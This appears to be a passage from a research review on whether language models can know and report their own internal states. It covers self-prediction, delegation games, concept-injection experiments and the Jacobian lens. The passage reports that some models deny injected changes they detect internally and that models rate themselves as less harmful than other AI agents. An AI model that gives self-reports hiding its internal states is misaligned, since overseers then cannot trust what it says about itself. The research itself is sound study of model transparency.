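The dilemmas show the largest gap. Naphade and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 750 of them and kept the 196 on which a panel of three models, including Gemini itself, disagreed strongly. They also compared each model's forecast of its decision with its immediate verdict, to see which came closer to what it decided after reasoning. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

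KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the distribution over the options after reasoning and q is the forecast or the immediate verdict. Suppose a model chooses the first option with probability 0.8 after reasoning, gives it 0.5 in its immediate verdict and forecasts 0.7. The divergence is about 0.19 for the verdict and 0.03 for the forecast. GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer than its immediate verdicts in this way, which the team took as proof that models have latent access to their long-term behaviour.

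That conclusion is too strong, and the team's analysis of Qwen3-32B suggests another explanation. When asked for a forecast, the model spread its attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma. Copying this attention pattern into a run that asked for an immediate verdict reproduced 23.9 per cent of the change in its answer. The team conjectures that wider attention leads to broader and more careful analysis. If so, asking for a forecast may have worked by getting the model to consider the dilemma more thoroughly, which requires no self-knowledge.

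Models do worst at predicting their broader tendencies, where self-knowledge would be most useful. Blandfort and Pawar report that when models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves were almost unrelated to how they behaved (a correlation of 0.04). The models did have distinctive tendencies to predict. In some tests of how AI agents follow rules, the team estimates that about 97 per cent of the reliable variation was specific to the model. Showing a model its own test results raised the correlation to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same results as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. Models were also biased in their own favour, estimating that they would behave harmfully 15 percentage points less often than AI agents in general. The frontier models in the study were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

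### Whether the decision and the report share a mechanism

It is hard to tell from behavioural tests whether a model is repeating a stored fact about its preference or giving a report that depends on the preference itself. In October 2026, Atkinson and colleagues proposed looking inside the model to see whether the parts that matter for making a decision also matter for reporting it. Their main result, described earlier, was that these parts overlapped more in models that reported accurately. Their other experiments suggest why accurate reporting appears in only some models.

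One team trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on the kind of random preferences that Plunkett and colleagues used. All five learned to choose according to those preferences, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report them accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which the team can't fully explain.

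Where a preference is stored in a model seems to affect how well the model can report it. A mid-sized model with 40 layers reported its preferences much more accurately when the team trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained every layer. Training only the later layers didn't help. The team hypothesizes that the model already has machinery for putting information into words, and that a preference must be stored early enough for this machinery to use it. A preference stored in later layers can still affect the model's choice, but it arrives too late to be reported.

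To test the overlap causally, the team ranked the parts of a trained adapter by their contribution to one task, switched on only the highest-ranked parts and tested the model on the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This would be expected if the same parts drive both the choice and the report.

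All the accurate reporters were built on a later training checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on an earlier one, so the overlap might reflect how long the model had trained. Atkinson and colleagues also compared 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint, which avoids this problem, and found only a weak correlation between overlap and accuracy (0.197, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.006 to 0.375). Some inaccurate reporters also score higher than some accurate ones, so the method can distinguish groups better than it can judge a single model. The team suggests that an accurate model with little overlap may be a "correct confabulator", which reports its preferences correctly through a process unrelated to its choices. If so, the method is imprecise partly because overlap measures something other than accuracy, but the present data can't show how much of the imprecision this explains.

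### Acting on confidence

Self-knowledge also includes knowing one's own limits. A lender, for example, would want a model to refer a difficult application to a person. A model asked how sure it is may give an answer that merely sounds right. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) instead adapted tests that psychologists use on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial.

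In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the team tries to get as many right as possible. The model first sees how the teammate did on a set of earlier questions (50, according to Ackerman's (2026) summary at the ICLR conference). A model that can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong should pass those to the teammate. But a model might also pass questions that look hard for anyone, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, length and the model's estimate of how many educated people would know the answer.

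For some models, the game could also use the probabilities they had given to the possible answers when they took the same questions as an ordinary test. Ackerman measured their uncertainty as entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that gives 0.97 to one option and 0.01 to each of the others has about 0.24 bits. If the model can use its uncertainty, it should delegate more often when entropy is high.

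Many of the 17 models did this to some extent. After the controls, the correlation between delegating and entropy reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, and the correlation between a model's decisions and whether it had originally got the question right was at most about 0.3. Surface cues often mattered as much or more, and sometimes misled the models. For example, several passed on questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its teammate well enough for the team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone. It did so on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

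The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test without its answer, is told that the answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. To avoid repeating itself, it has to work out what it would have said. Since models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, Ackerman also ran a version in which the first answer had supposedly been lost in transmission, and calculated

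lift = (change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) / (1 − change rate in the neutral version).

If a model changes 30 per cent of its answers in the neutral version and 65 per cent in the game, its lift is 0.35/0.70 = 0.5, which is about the highest any model achieved. Some models may have succeeded by choosing implausible options or answering more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that these strategies could not explain.

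The models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain. This suggests that they don't anticipate their answers as people would, since someone who is sure what they said last time should find it easy to say something else. A strong preference for an answer may make it harder to avoid, even when the model has the information it needs.

These tests have an advantage over self-reports, because training text is unlikely to contain the right move for an unfamiliar game. They don't rule out stored knowledge, since a model may have learned in training that it is bad at certain kinds of questions. Ackerman thinks this is unlikely to fully explain the results, because models did just as well with obscure facts. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones generally did better, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

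## Noticing a change to one's own internal state

Tests of delegation and confidence can't fully separate a model's current uncertainty from what it learned in training about its weak points, because researchers usually have no independent record of the model's internal state. Concept injection avoids this problem by changing the state in a known way. Researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's activations, then ask the model whether it notices anything.

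### How an injection experiment works

Lindsey built each vector from a simple request. He recorded the model's activations at one layer for the prompt "Tell me about bread", at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words:

v = h(bread) − average of h(other words).

He injected the concept by steering the model with this vector at the same layer. The injection began just before the question and continued while the model wrote its answer. The prompt was identical with and without an injection, so it contained no information about whether a concept had been injected.

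The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and would do so on half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Another language model graded the replies. Studies of this kind report up to four rates:

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Detection | Injected trials in which the model reports a thought |
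| False alarms | Trials without an injection in which the model reports a thought |
| Detection and naming | Injected trials in which the model reports a thought and names the right concept |
| Forced naming | Injected trials in which the researcher writes "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for the model, and it goes on to name the right concept |

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the pretrained-only version of Gemma-3-27B reported detecting a thought in about 40 per cent of trials with an injection and 42.3 per cent of trials without one.

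Noticing a change is a better test of self-knowledge than naming it, because adding a "bread" vector makes the model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it has noticed anything. Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* reports that Lindsey also considers the noticing more interesting than the naming.

### Results from Claude models

Lindsey ran the experiment on nine Claude models from 2024 and 2025. The two most capable, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine gave a false alarm in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

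In one trial, Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything about loudness, so it couldn't have inferred the thought from its own words. It also called the thought "overly intense", but he warns that the model may have confabulated such details.

Lindsey also tested some less interesting explanations. An injection might make a model say yes to everything, but the same vectors didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions. An injection might also make the model more likely to write about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would let it do so. He therefore told the model that if it detected nothing, it could discuss any concept it liked. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials. Random vectors had much less effect. Opus 4.1 noticed them in only 9 of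 100 trials, even when they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength.

The explanation in the prompt mattered a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

Three further tasks tested related abilities. In the first, Lindsey injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence. Models could often repeat the sentence and also name the word they were "thinking about", so the injection hadn't simply replaced what they read. In the second, he inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called it an accident. When he also injected "bread" into the activations from before the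 answer, Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it, much like the people who explained choosing a photograph they had rejected. Injecting the word after the answer had no similar effect, which suggests that the model was checking its earlier activations. In the third, models were told to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, or while trying not to. The word's vector was more strongly present when they were told to think about it.

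### Noticing without naming

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both reported a thought and named it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) scored detection and naming separately. They tested two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, on Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 more. Neither model gave a false alarm, but this was checked in only 30 trials for one model and 50 for the other. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9 per cent of injections but named the concept in only 13.9 per cent. Llama detected 31.7 per cent and named 12.9 per cent. These rates exclude garbled and off-topic replies, which strong injections often cause.

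Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 per cent of these guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. The wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant words for concrete things, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had a vague idea of the content, one would expect near misses, such as "rivers" for "oceans". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. It names the concept correctly only when the steering makes that word likely enough to write.

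If this is correct, it should be possible to change naming without changing detection much. Three more experiments support this prediction. In the first, the model's side of the conversation began with the injected word, such as "Bread.", instead of "Ok." This hint improved naming more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, the largest gains were 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection. In the second, steering stopped before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in a later layer. In the third, Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer.

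Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people get a real signal that something has happened but invent an account of what it was. This separation between detecting a change and identifying it seems well supported for Qwen, but may not hold for every model. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61 per cent of injections but named the concept in only 3.3 per cent of trials, less often than it mentioned the concept under steering alone. Gemma-3-27B showed the opposite pattern. It named the concept in 31.3 per cent of trials when asked about its thoughts, but in only 3.3 per cent under the same steering without that question, so steering alone can't explain its correct answers.

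The content of an injection also affects whether a model notices it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma-3-27B detected "trees" in 97 per cent of trials and "monuments" in none. A model may therefore be sensitive to that content without being able to report it.

### How "no" becomes "yes"

In that study, researchers injected 500 concepts into Gemma-3-27B and traced what produces the "yes", using readable substitutes for the model's MLPs like those used for the graph of 36 + 59. They found "gate" features in later layers that push the model to answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. They also found "evidence carriers" in earlier layers, which become more active as the injection gets stronger. Each carrier responds to a different direction, and together they suppress the gates, so the model answers "yes" instead of its default "no".

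A toy version shows why this takes two stages. Let s be the strength of a push along some direction, with negative values for a push the opposite way. One carrier has activity a = max(0, 2s), another has b = max(0, −2s), and the gate's activity is

g = max(0, 10 − a − b).

With no push, g is 10 and the model says no. A push of 4 makes a = 8 and g = 2, and a push of −4 makes b = 8 and g = 2. The gate's activity therefore drops when the push is in either direction. A feature that only responded more strongly to one direction could not do this. The real gate features show this pattern, which may also explain why Lindsey found that the negative of a concept vector, which has no clear meaning, was noticed about as often as the concept itself.

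When the team reset the top 200 gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into ordinary ones made the model claim an injection in up to 25.1 per cent of trials. The gates therefore contribute substantially to detection, but they aren't the whole mechanism. The carriers are harder to isolate because there are hundreds of thousands of them, and removing a few makes little difference to detection. Some respond to a specific topic, such as geology when the concept is "granite", while others normally respond to interjections and changes of subject in informal text. Naming the concept depends mostly on other components in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

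The ability to tell injected trials from ordinary ones seems to come from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The team tested each released checkpoint of OLMo-3.1-32B and subtracted the false alarm rate from the detection rate. The difference was −11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, meaning that the model claimed a thought more often when there wasn't one, and +9.8 after direct preference optimisation. The improvement seems to depend on comparing answers, since training only on the better answers gave −13.5 and shuffling which answer counted as better gave +0.6. It is unclear why the comparison has this effect, since any of the subject areas in the training data was enough to produce it.

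Post-training may also hide some of the ability, because it often teaches models to deny having thoughts. When the team removed the direction that Gemma relies on to refuse requests, detection at a low strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The team also trained a single vector to improve the model's reports and left it on permanently. On 100 concepts outside its training set, detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. This is weaker evidence of a hidden ability, because the vector was trained on the task. But the same layers remained important afterwards, so the team thinks the vector mostly amplified an existing mechanism.

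*Latent Introspection* also found internal signs that a model had detected a change it denied. The researchers injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied the injection, but when they converted its middle-layer activations into word scores, they found a clear detection signal that faded in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection might work raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent and increased false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it did not detect the change internally.

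### A bias towards "yes"

An injection might also raise the score for "yes" whatever the question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by comparing its answers about injections with its answers to questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At the strongest setting, the injection raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when the question was about injections and by 3.22 when it was about ordinary facts. Across all 40 settings, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999. The shift towards "yes" entirely explained the model's apparent success at detection, which reached 97.3 per cent after correction for its usual preference for "no". Without that correction, the model still leaned towards "no" on average even at the strongest setting, because its score for "yes" relative to "no" started at −3.96.

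This result doesn't carry over directly to larger models. Lindsey found no general bias towards "yes" in Claude, and Lederman and Mahowald found little in Qwen. But Lederman and Mahowald found a bias on questions that resembled the one about injections. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into a different model as one into itself. Even at one of the more promising settings, it answered yes in 29 per cent of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself, so this narrower bias doesn't explain the whole effect, but it probably explains some of the detections.

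A test can avoid the problem by not asking a yes-or-no question. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama ten sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked which it was. The model answered correctly up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was this high only for injections in the first few layers. In later layers it fell to chance, probably because too few layers remained to turn the disturbance into an answer.

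*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, from September 2026, combined the two kinds of question. The model saw ten labelled words and had to give the label of the altered one or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the reply, so they needed no judge and the model had no text of its own to draw on. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of trials with an injection, averaged over six sets of labels. The researchers had first selected the 300 concepts that the models located best, which gave the models an advantage. False alarms were much more common than in Lindsey's experiment. Llama named a position in 37 per cent of trials without an injection, and the other two models did so in 11 or 12 per cent.

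The study identified two small groups of attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention. About 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it names. When the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the model named the position from the router heads' injection in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the position from the gate heads' injection in 3 to 5 per cent.

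This seems to conflict with *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, in which MLPs mattered most and removing whole attention layers made little difference. The two studies probably differ because their tasks do. In Lindsey's set-up, the injection continues up to the point where the model answers, so the disturbance is already present there. When the injection affects only one earlier word, attention has to carry the information to the answer. Both studies found that one part of the network determines whether the model reports a change and another helps supply the details.

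### How easy the change is to find

Locating an injection is less impressive if the injection leaves an obvious trace. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues compared OLMo 3 32B's answers with those of a linear probe at different points in pretraining. They injected a vector four times as long as a typical activation into one of nine sentences. The model had to say which sentence it was, and the probe had to identify the sentence from the model's activation at the point where the model would answer.

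| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was available almost from the start, but the model learned to report it much later. It learned this without post-training, whereas models in the same family answered the yes-or-no question correctly only after preference training. The tasks differ, and a base model may be able to compare nine sentences before it has learned to say "no" by default.

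Attention spreads some trace of a large disturbance to later positions even in an untrained network. After a very strong injection, a probe on three networks with random weights identified the sentence 31.5 per cent of the time just after the list and 21.5 per cent of the time 256 tokens later.

Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model could succeed at this task without a general ability to inspect its own computation. That seems right, although a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the same information. The probe also had the advantage of training on 288 labelled examples at a time, while the model had none. The results also depend heavily on the setting. The finished model's accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent when the injection was at layer 6 instead of layer 0, but the probe still reached 83.1 per cent. A poor score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks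 the ability.

### Reports that carry no information

The most thoroughly negative result comes from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026). Ferrara altered part of a model's computation while it processed questions from standard benchmarks, and asked the model whether anything had changed. Because he had made the change himself, he could check the model's answers. He also included three comparisons designed to rule out other explanations: sham trials with no change, to rule out a habit of saying yes; random disturbances meant to do as much damage as the real change, to rule out a reaction to damage in general; and a separate copy of the model that saw only the visible text, to rule out guesses based on the output.

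Ferrara measured how well the reports separated altered runs from sham runs with

AUROC = P(altered run scores higher) + ½ P(the two scores are equal),

where the score is how strongly the model reports a change. A perfect detector gets 1. A model that gives the same answer every time gets 0.5, because every pair is a tie. None of the eight open models in the study, which had up to 15 billion parameters, did better than chance. For the two that Ferrara tested most heavily, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the combined score over 11,216 pairs was about 0.5007. That sample was large enough to show that any real advantage was below 0.15 percentage points.

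The test could have detected the ability if it had been there. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that Ferrara trained to report such changes got all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials right. Probes on the two most heavily tested models, which did not have this training, also detected whether a change had been made, with accuracies of 75 and 95.8 per cent. The original Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it gave lower confidence after an alteration, and this difference separated altered from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.647. Some information about the alteration therefore reached the model's output, though not its yes-or-no answer.

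Ferrara's result is strong evidence about these models and this way of asking, but it doesn't contradict Lindsey's. Ferrara's methods included scaling activations, setting them to zero and adding noise, and models are generally worse at noticing meaningless disturbances than concepts. He also required the models to reply in a fixed data format. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a rigid answer format greatly reduced detection in Gemma-3-27B, though not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. His control for damage was properly matched in only one of the eight models, but this would have mattered more if the models had succeeded.

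### An injected thought or an unusual prompt

Singh and colleagues asked whether these tasks require a model to use its internal states in any special way. They began with an older kind of experiment, in which researchers derive a label from a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Ji-An and colleagues ran this experiment in 2025 with sentences about ethical and unethical actions, and took the models' success as evidence that the models could monitor their own activations.

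A model may not need to inspect the activations to predict the labels derived from them. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used only the initial embeddings of the words, before the model had processed them, and these classifiers did as well as the models or better. When the researchers used a label that no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

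They found the same problem in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which tested whether models could report the strength of conflicting beliefs, such as when a text claims that the capital of France is Rome. Llama 3 70B correctly predicted the strength of its original belief 46 per cent of the time. A classifier given only the embeddings for "France" and "Rome" was correct 50 per cent of the time. Neither experiment therefore shows privileged access, although models may still have it.

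Concept injection doesn't have this weakness, because the text is the same in trials with and without an injection. But every injected trial is also unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing something odd without detecting that it comes from a change to its activations. To separate these two possibilities, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

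When the only options were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they also often classified the gaslight trials, in which the text had been manipulated, as injections. When the researchers added text manipulation as a third option, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also came close to Lindsey's results with two options but failed with three. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity.

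The two-option result is less damaging than it looks, because a model that has just been told it is obsessed with bread might reasonably call this an injected thought if the only alternative is to say that nothing happened. The three-option result is more serious because the right answer was available. Still, not everything unusual in a prompt triggers a report. Lederman and Mahowald made the model appear to say "Bread." for no reason, and without an injection it never claimed to detect a thought. In the ten-position task, models did not reliably pick out the concept word's position when the word itself was put into the text. The gaslight prompt may be especially confusing because it refers to the model's thoughts.

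### Whether noticing an anomaly counts

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* argues that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspective access, not an alternative to it, if the anomaly is internal, causes the report, doesn't reach the report through the model's own earlier words, and isn't just translated directly into an answer. People can notice that they feel strange without knowing why, and few would deny that this is self-knowledge.

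This is a good reply to anyone who says the models have no access to their internal states at all, because the text is held fixed and only the state is left to notice. The results also count against the simplest mechanism Singh and colleagues describe, a rule that reports any activation longer than some threshold. In the ten-position task, random vectors as long as the concept vectors left accuracy below chance, so length alone can't explain the models' success. But the reply relies on a weaker notion of introspection than Singh and colleagues do. They want evidence that the model represents its state as its own, and an anomaly detector could work without doing so. They also accept that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where that content came from, so even success with three options wouldn't convince them.

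Supporters of the stronger claim would need to show that the process behind the reports is separate from ordinary text processing. They could test this by disabling the gates and checking whether the model stops reporting injections but still notices a contradiction or an out-of-place word in a prompt. Ferrara proposes weakening injections until they no longer measurably change the words the model is likely to write. If the model could still detect them, its reports would be hard to explain as a side effect of disturbed output.

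Sceptics would need to show that the same mechanism responds to both kinds of trial. If the gaslight prompt suppresses Gemma's gate features just as an injection does, then the gates probably respond to irregularity in general. If the gates stay active and the model outputs "injection" anyway, its mistake has another cause and is weak evidence about the gates. Sceptics would also need results from larger models, since Hahami et al. and Ferrara used models with at most 15 billion parameters, and the clearest positive results come from much larger ones.

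Neither side yet has evidence about the states that matter most in practice, which are those that arise in ordinary use. Lindsey acknowledges that injection puts a model in a situation it never meets in training or ordinary use. A model that can notice an injected vector may still be unable to report a state that arose normally, such as the rough sum that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes before answering 95.

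## Which internal contents a model can report and direct

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which presents a way to find the contents of a model's activations that the model can put into words during ordinary use. They found that the model also relies on these contents for multi-step reasoning and can call some of them up on instruction. These contents are a small part of the model's internal activity, and much of what it does well doesn't depend on them. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

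### The Jacobian lens

A language model computes a score for every token by multiplying the final vector of its residual stream by the unembedding matrix W_U, a fixed table of numbers. An older tool, the logit lens, applies W_U to the vector at an earlier layer, as though the remaining layers did nothing. This works quite well in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones, where the model stores information in a different form.

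The Jacobian lens corrects for this by measuring what the remaining layers usually do. Suppose a researcher slightly nudges the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The nudge changes the final vector at that position and at later ones. For a small enough nudge, a table of numbers called the Jacobian matrix gives the size of every change. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these matrices for 1,000 passages of text and averaged them over the passages, over the positions t, and over the current and later positions t′ where the effect could appear:

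J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation, they replace all the remaining layers with this average:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally applies before it computes its scores. The result is a ranked list of tokens. The top ones are the words that this activation would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later.

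Averaging separates what an activation stands for from how the model uses it in a particular passage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a push along one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 in three passages. It also raises the score for "eight" by 0.9 in the first passage, where the question is how many legs the animal has, but doesn't affect that score in the other two. The averages are 0.5 for "spider" and 0.3 for "eight". Over a thousand passages, few of which would be about legs, the average for "eight" would fall towards zero, and the lens would label the direction "spider".

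### The J-space

The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction v in the activations, which Gurnee and colleagues call its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so someone who mixed enough of these vectors could build any activation at all. The team therefore defined the J-space as the set of activations that a small number of them can build:

h_J = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0,

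where k is usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest sum of this kind, and the remainder is everything else. The choice of k is somewhat arbitrary, but it has a basis in measurement. Beyond about 25 vectors, adding another typically improved the fit no more than adding a random direction would. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

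The readouts made sense only in layers from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network. In roughly the first third they were noise, either because nothing there is ready for the model to report or because the lens can't read what is there. In the last few layers they just showed the next token.

To find out whether the model uses a concept that the lens detects, the researchers swap it for another. If an activation contains an amount c_s of the original concept's vector v_s and an amount c_t of the replacement's vector v_t, the edited activation is

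h′ = h + (c_t − c_s)v_s + (c_s − c_t)v_t.

For example, if there are 4 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the edit subtracts 3.5 units of "spider" and adds 3.5 of "ant". Everything outside those two directions stays the same.

### Reporting a concept

In the simplest test, the team told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the answer, and the model said "Soccer". When the team swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby".

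This result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. A harder test used concept vectors built without the lens, by Lindsey's method from the injection experiments. The team split each vector into its J-space part, which held a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. They then rescaled both parts to the same size and swapped each in turn. The new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials for the J-space part and 5 per cent for the remainder, compared with 88 per cent for pure J-lens vectors. When the team held the concept's J-space values fixed, the remainder had no effect, so its small influence seems to have passed through the J-space.

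The team also adapted the injection experiment. They began the model's reply for it with a claim to have detected a thought, so the test measures whether the model can name the thought, not whether it notices one. Without an injection, the model's most likely guess was "elephant", which already appeared in the readout while the model read the question. When the team added the vector for "lightning" to the user's message, the model named lightning when it had to identify the thought, and not earlier in the reply. The effect depended heavily on a small set of attention heads that carry J-space contents from one position to another. Disabling the top 1 per cent of these heads cut the rate of correct naming from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

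### From eight legs to six

These contents matter more if the model also uses them to reason, so Gurnee and colleagues tested prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. Swapping its representation for that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

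On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent of its depth, which suggests that the later layers use the concept to look up the number of legs. If the concept swap worked only because the vector for "ant" already contained a little of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

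The J-space part again produced most of the effect. The team built vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, and the J-space part held about 10 to 15 per cent of their variance. Swapping that part alone changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of 90 questions, about as often as swapping pure J-lens vectors did. Swapping the remainder changed it as intended on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the team held the concept's J-space values fixed.

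Several processes can use the same vector. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector changed the model's answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. But success varied widely by subject. The swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number tokens may not match the form in which the model uses numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap improved the overall success rate.

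Larger numbers did appear in the readouts. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top rank in the lens at successively later layers, in the order the calculation requires.

### Writing Spanish and calling it French

A model can use information without being able to report it. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and several tasks that depend on the passage's language. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question.

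| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it includes one French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

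The results were similar for eight passages. The model kept writing fluent Spanish, so something in it must still have represented the language as Spanish, but its report no longer reflected that. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all these tasks, including those that the swap didn't affect. Finding a concept in the J-space is therefore not enough to show that the model is using it for the task.

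In other cases, the information does not enter the J-space until someone asks for it. A model that continues text with a fixed line width must track how many characters it has written. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, number words almost never appeared in the readouts, and swapping them did not change where it broke the line. When the team asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, a swap changed the answer from F to S.

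Gurnee and colleagues call processing that doesn't depend on the J-space "automatic". To measure how much the model could do with its J-space suppressed, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers, sparing any for words the model was about to output. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice exams and on judging whether a text was positive or negative hardly changed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, describes this as deleting the J-space entirely, which overstates what the team removed.

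Removing J-space content hurt the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. The team's explanation is that the model doesn't have to hold intermediate results in the J-space if it has written them down. If so, this is another reason why written reasoning matters more on harder problems, as the experiments with planted errors showed.

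### Holding a thought in mind

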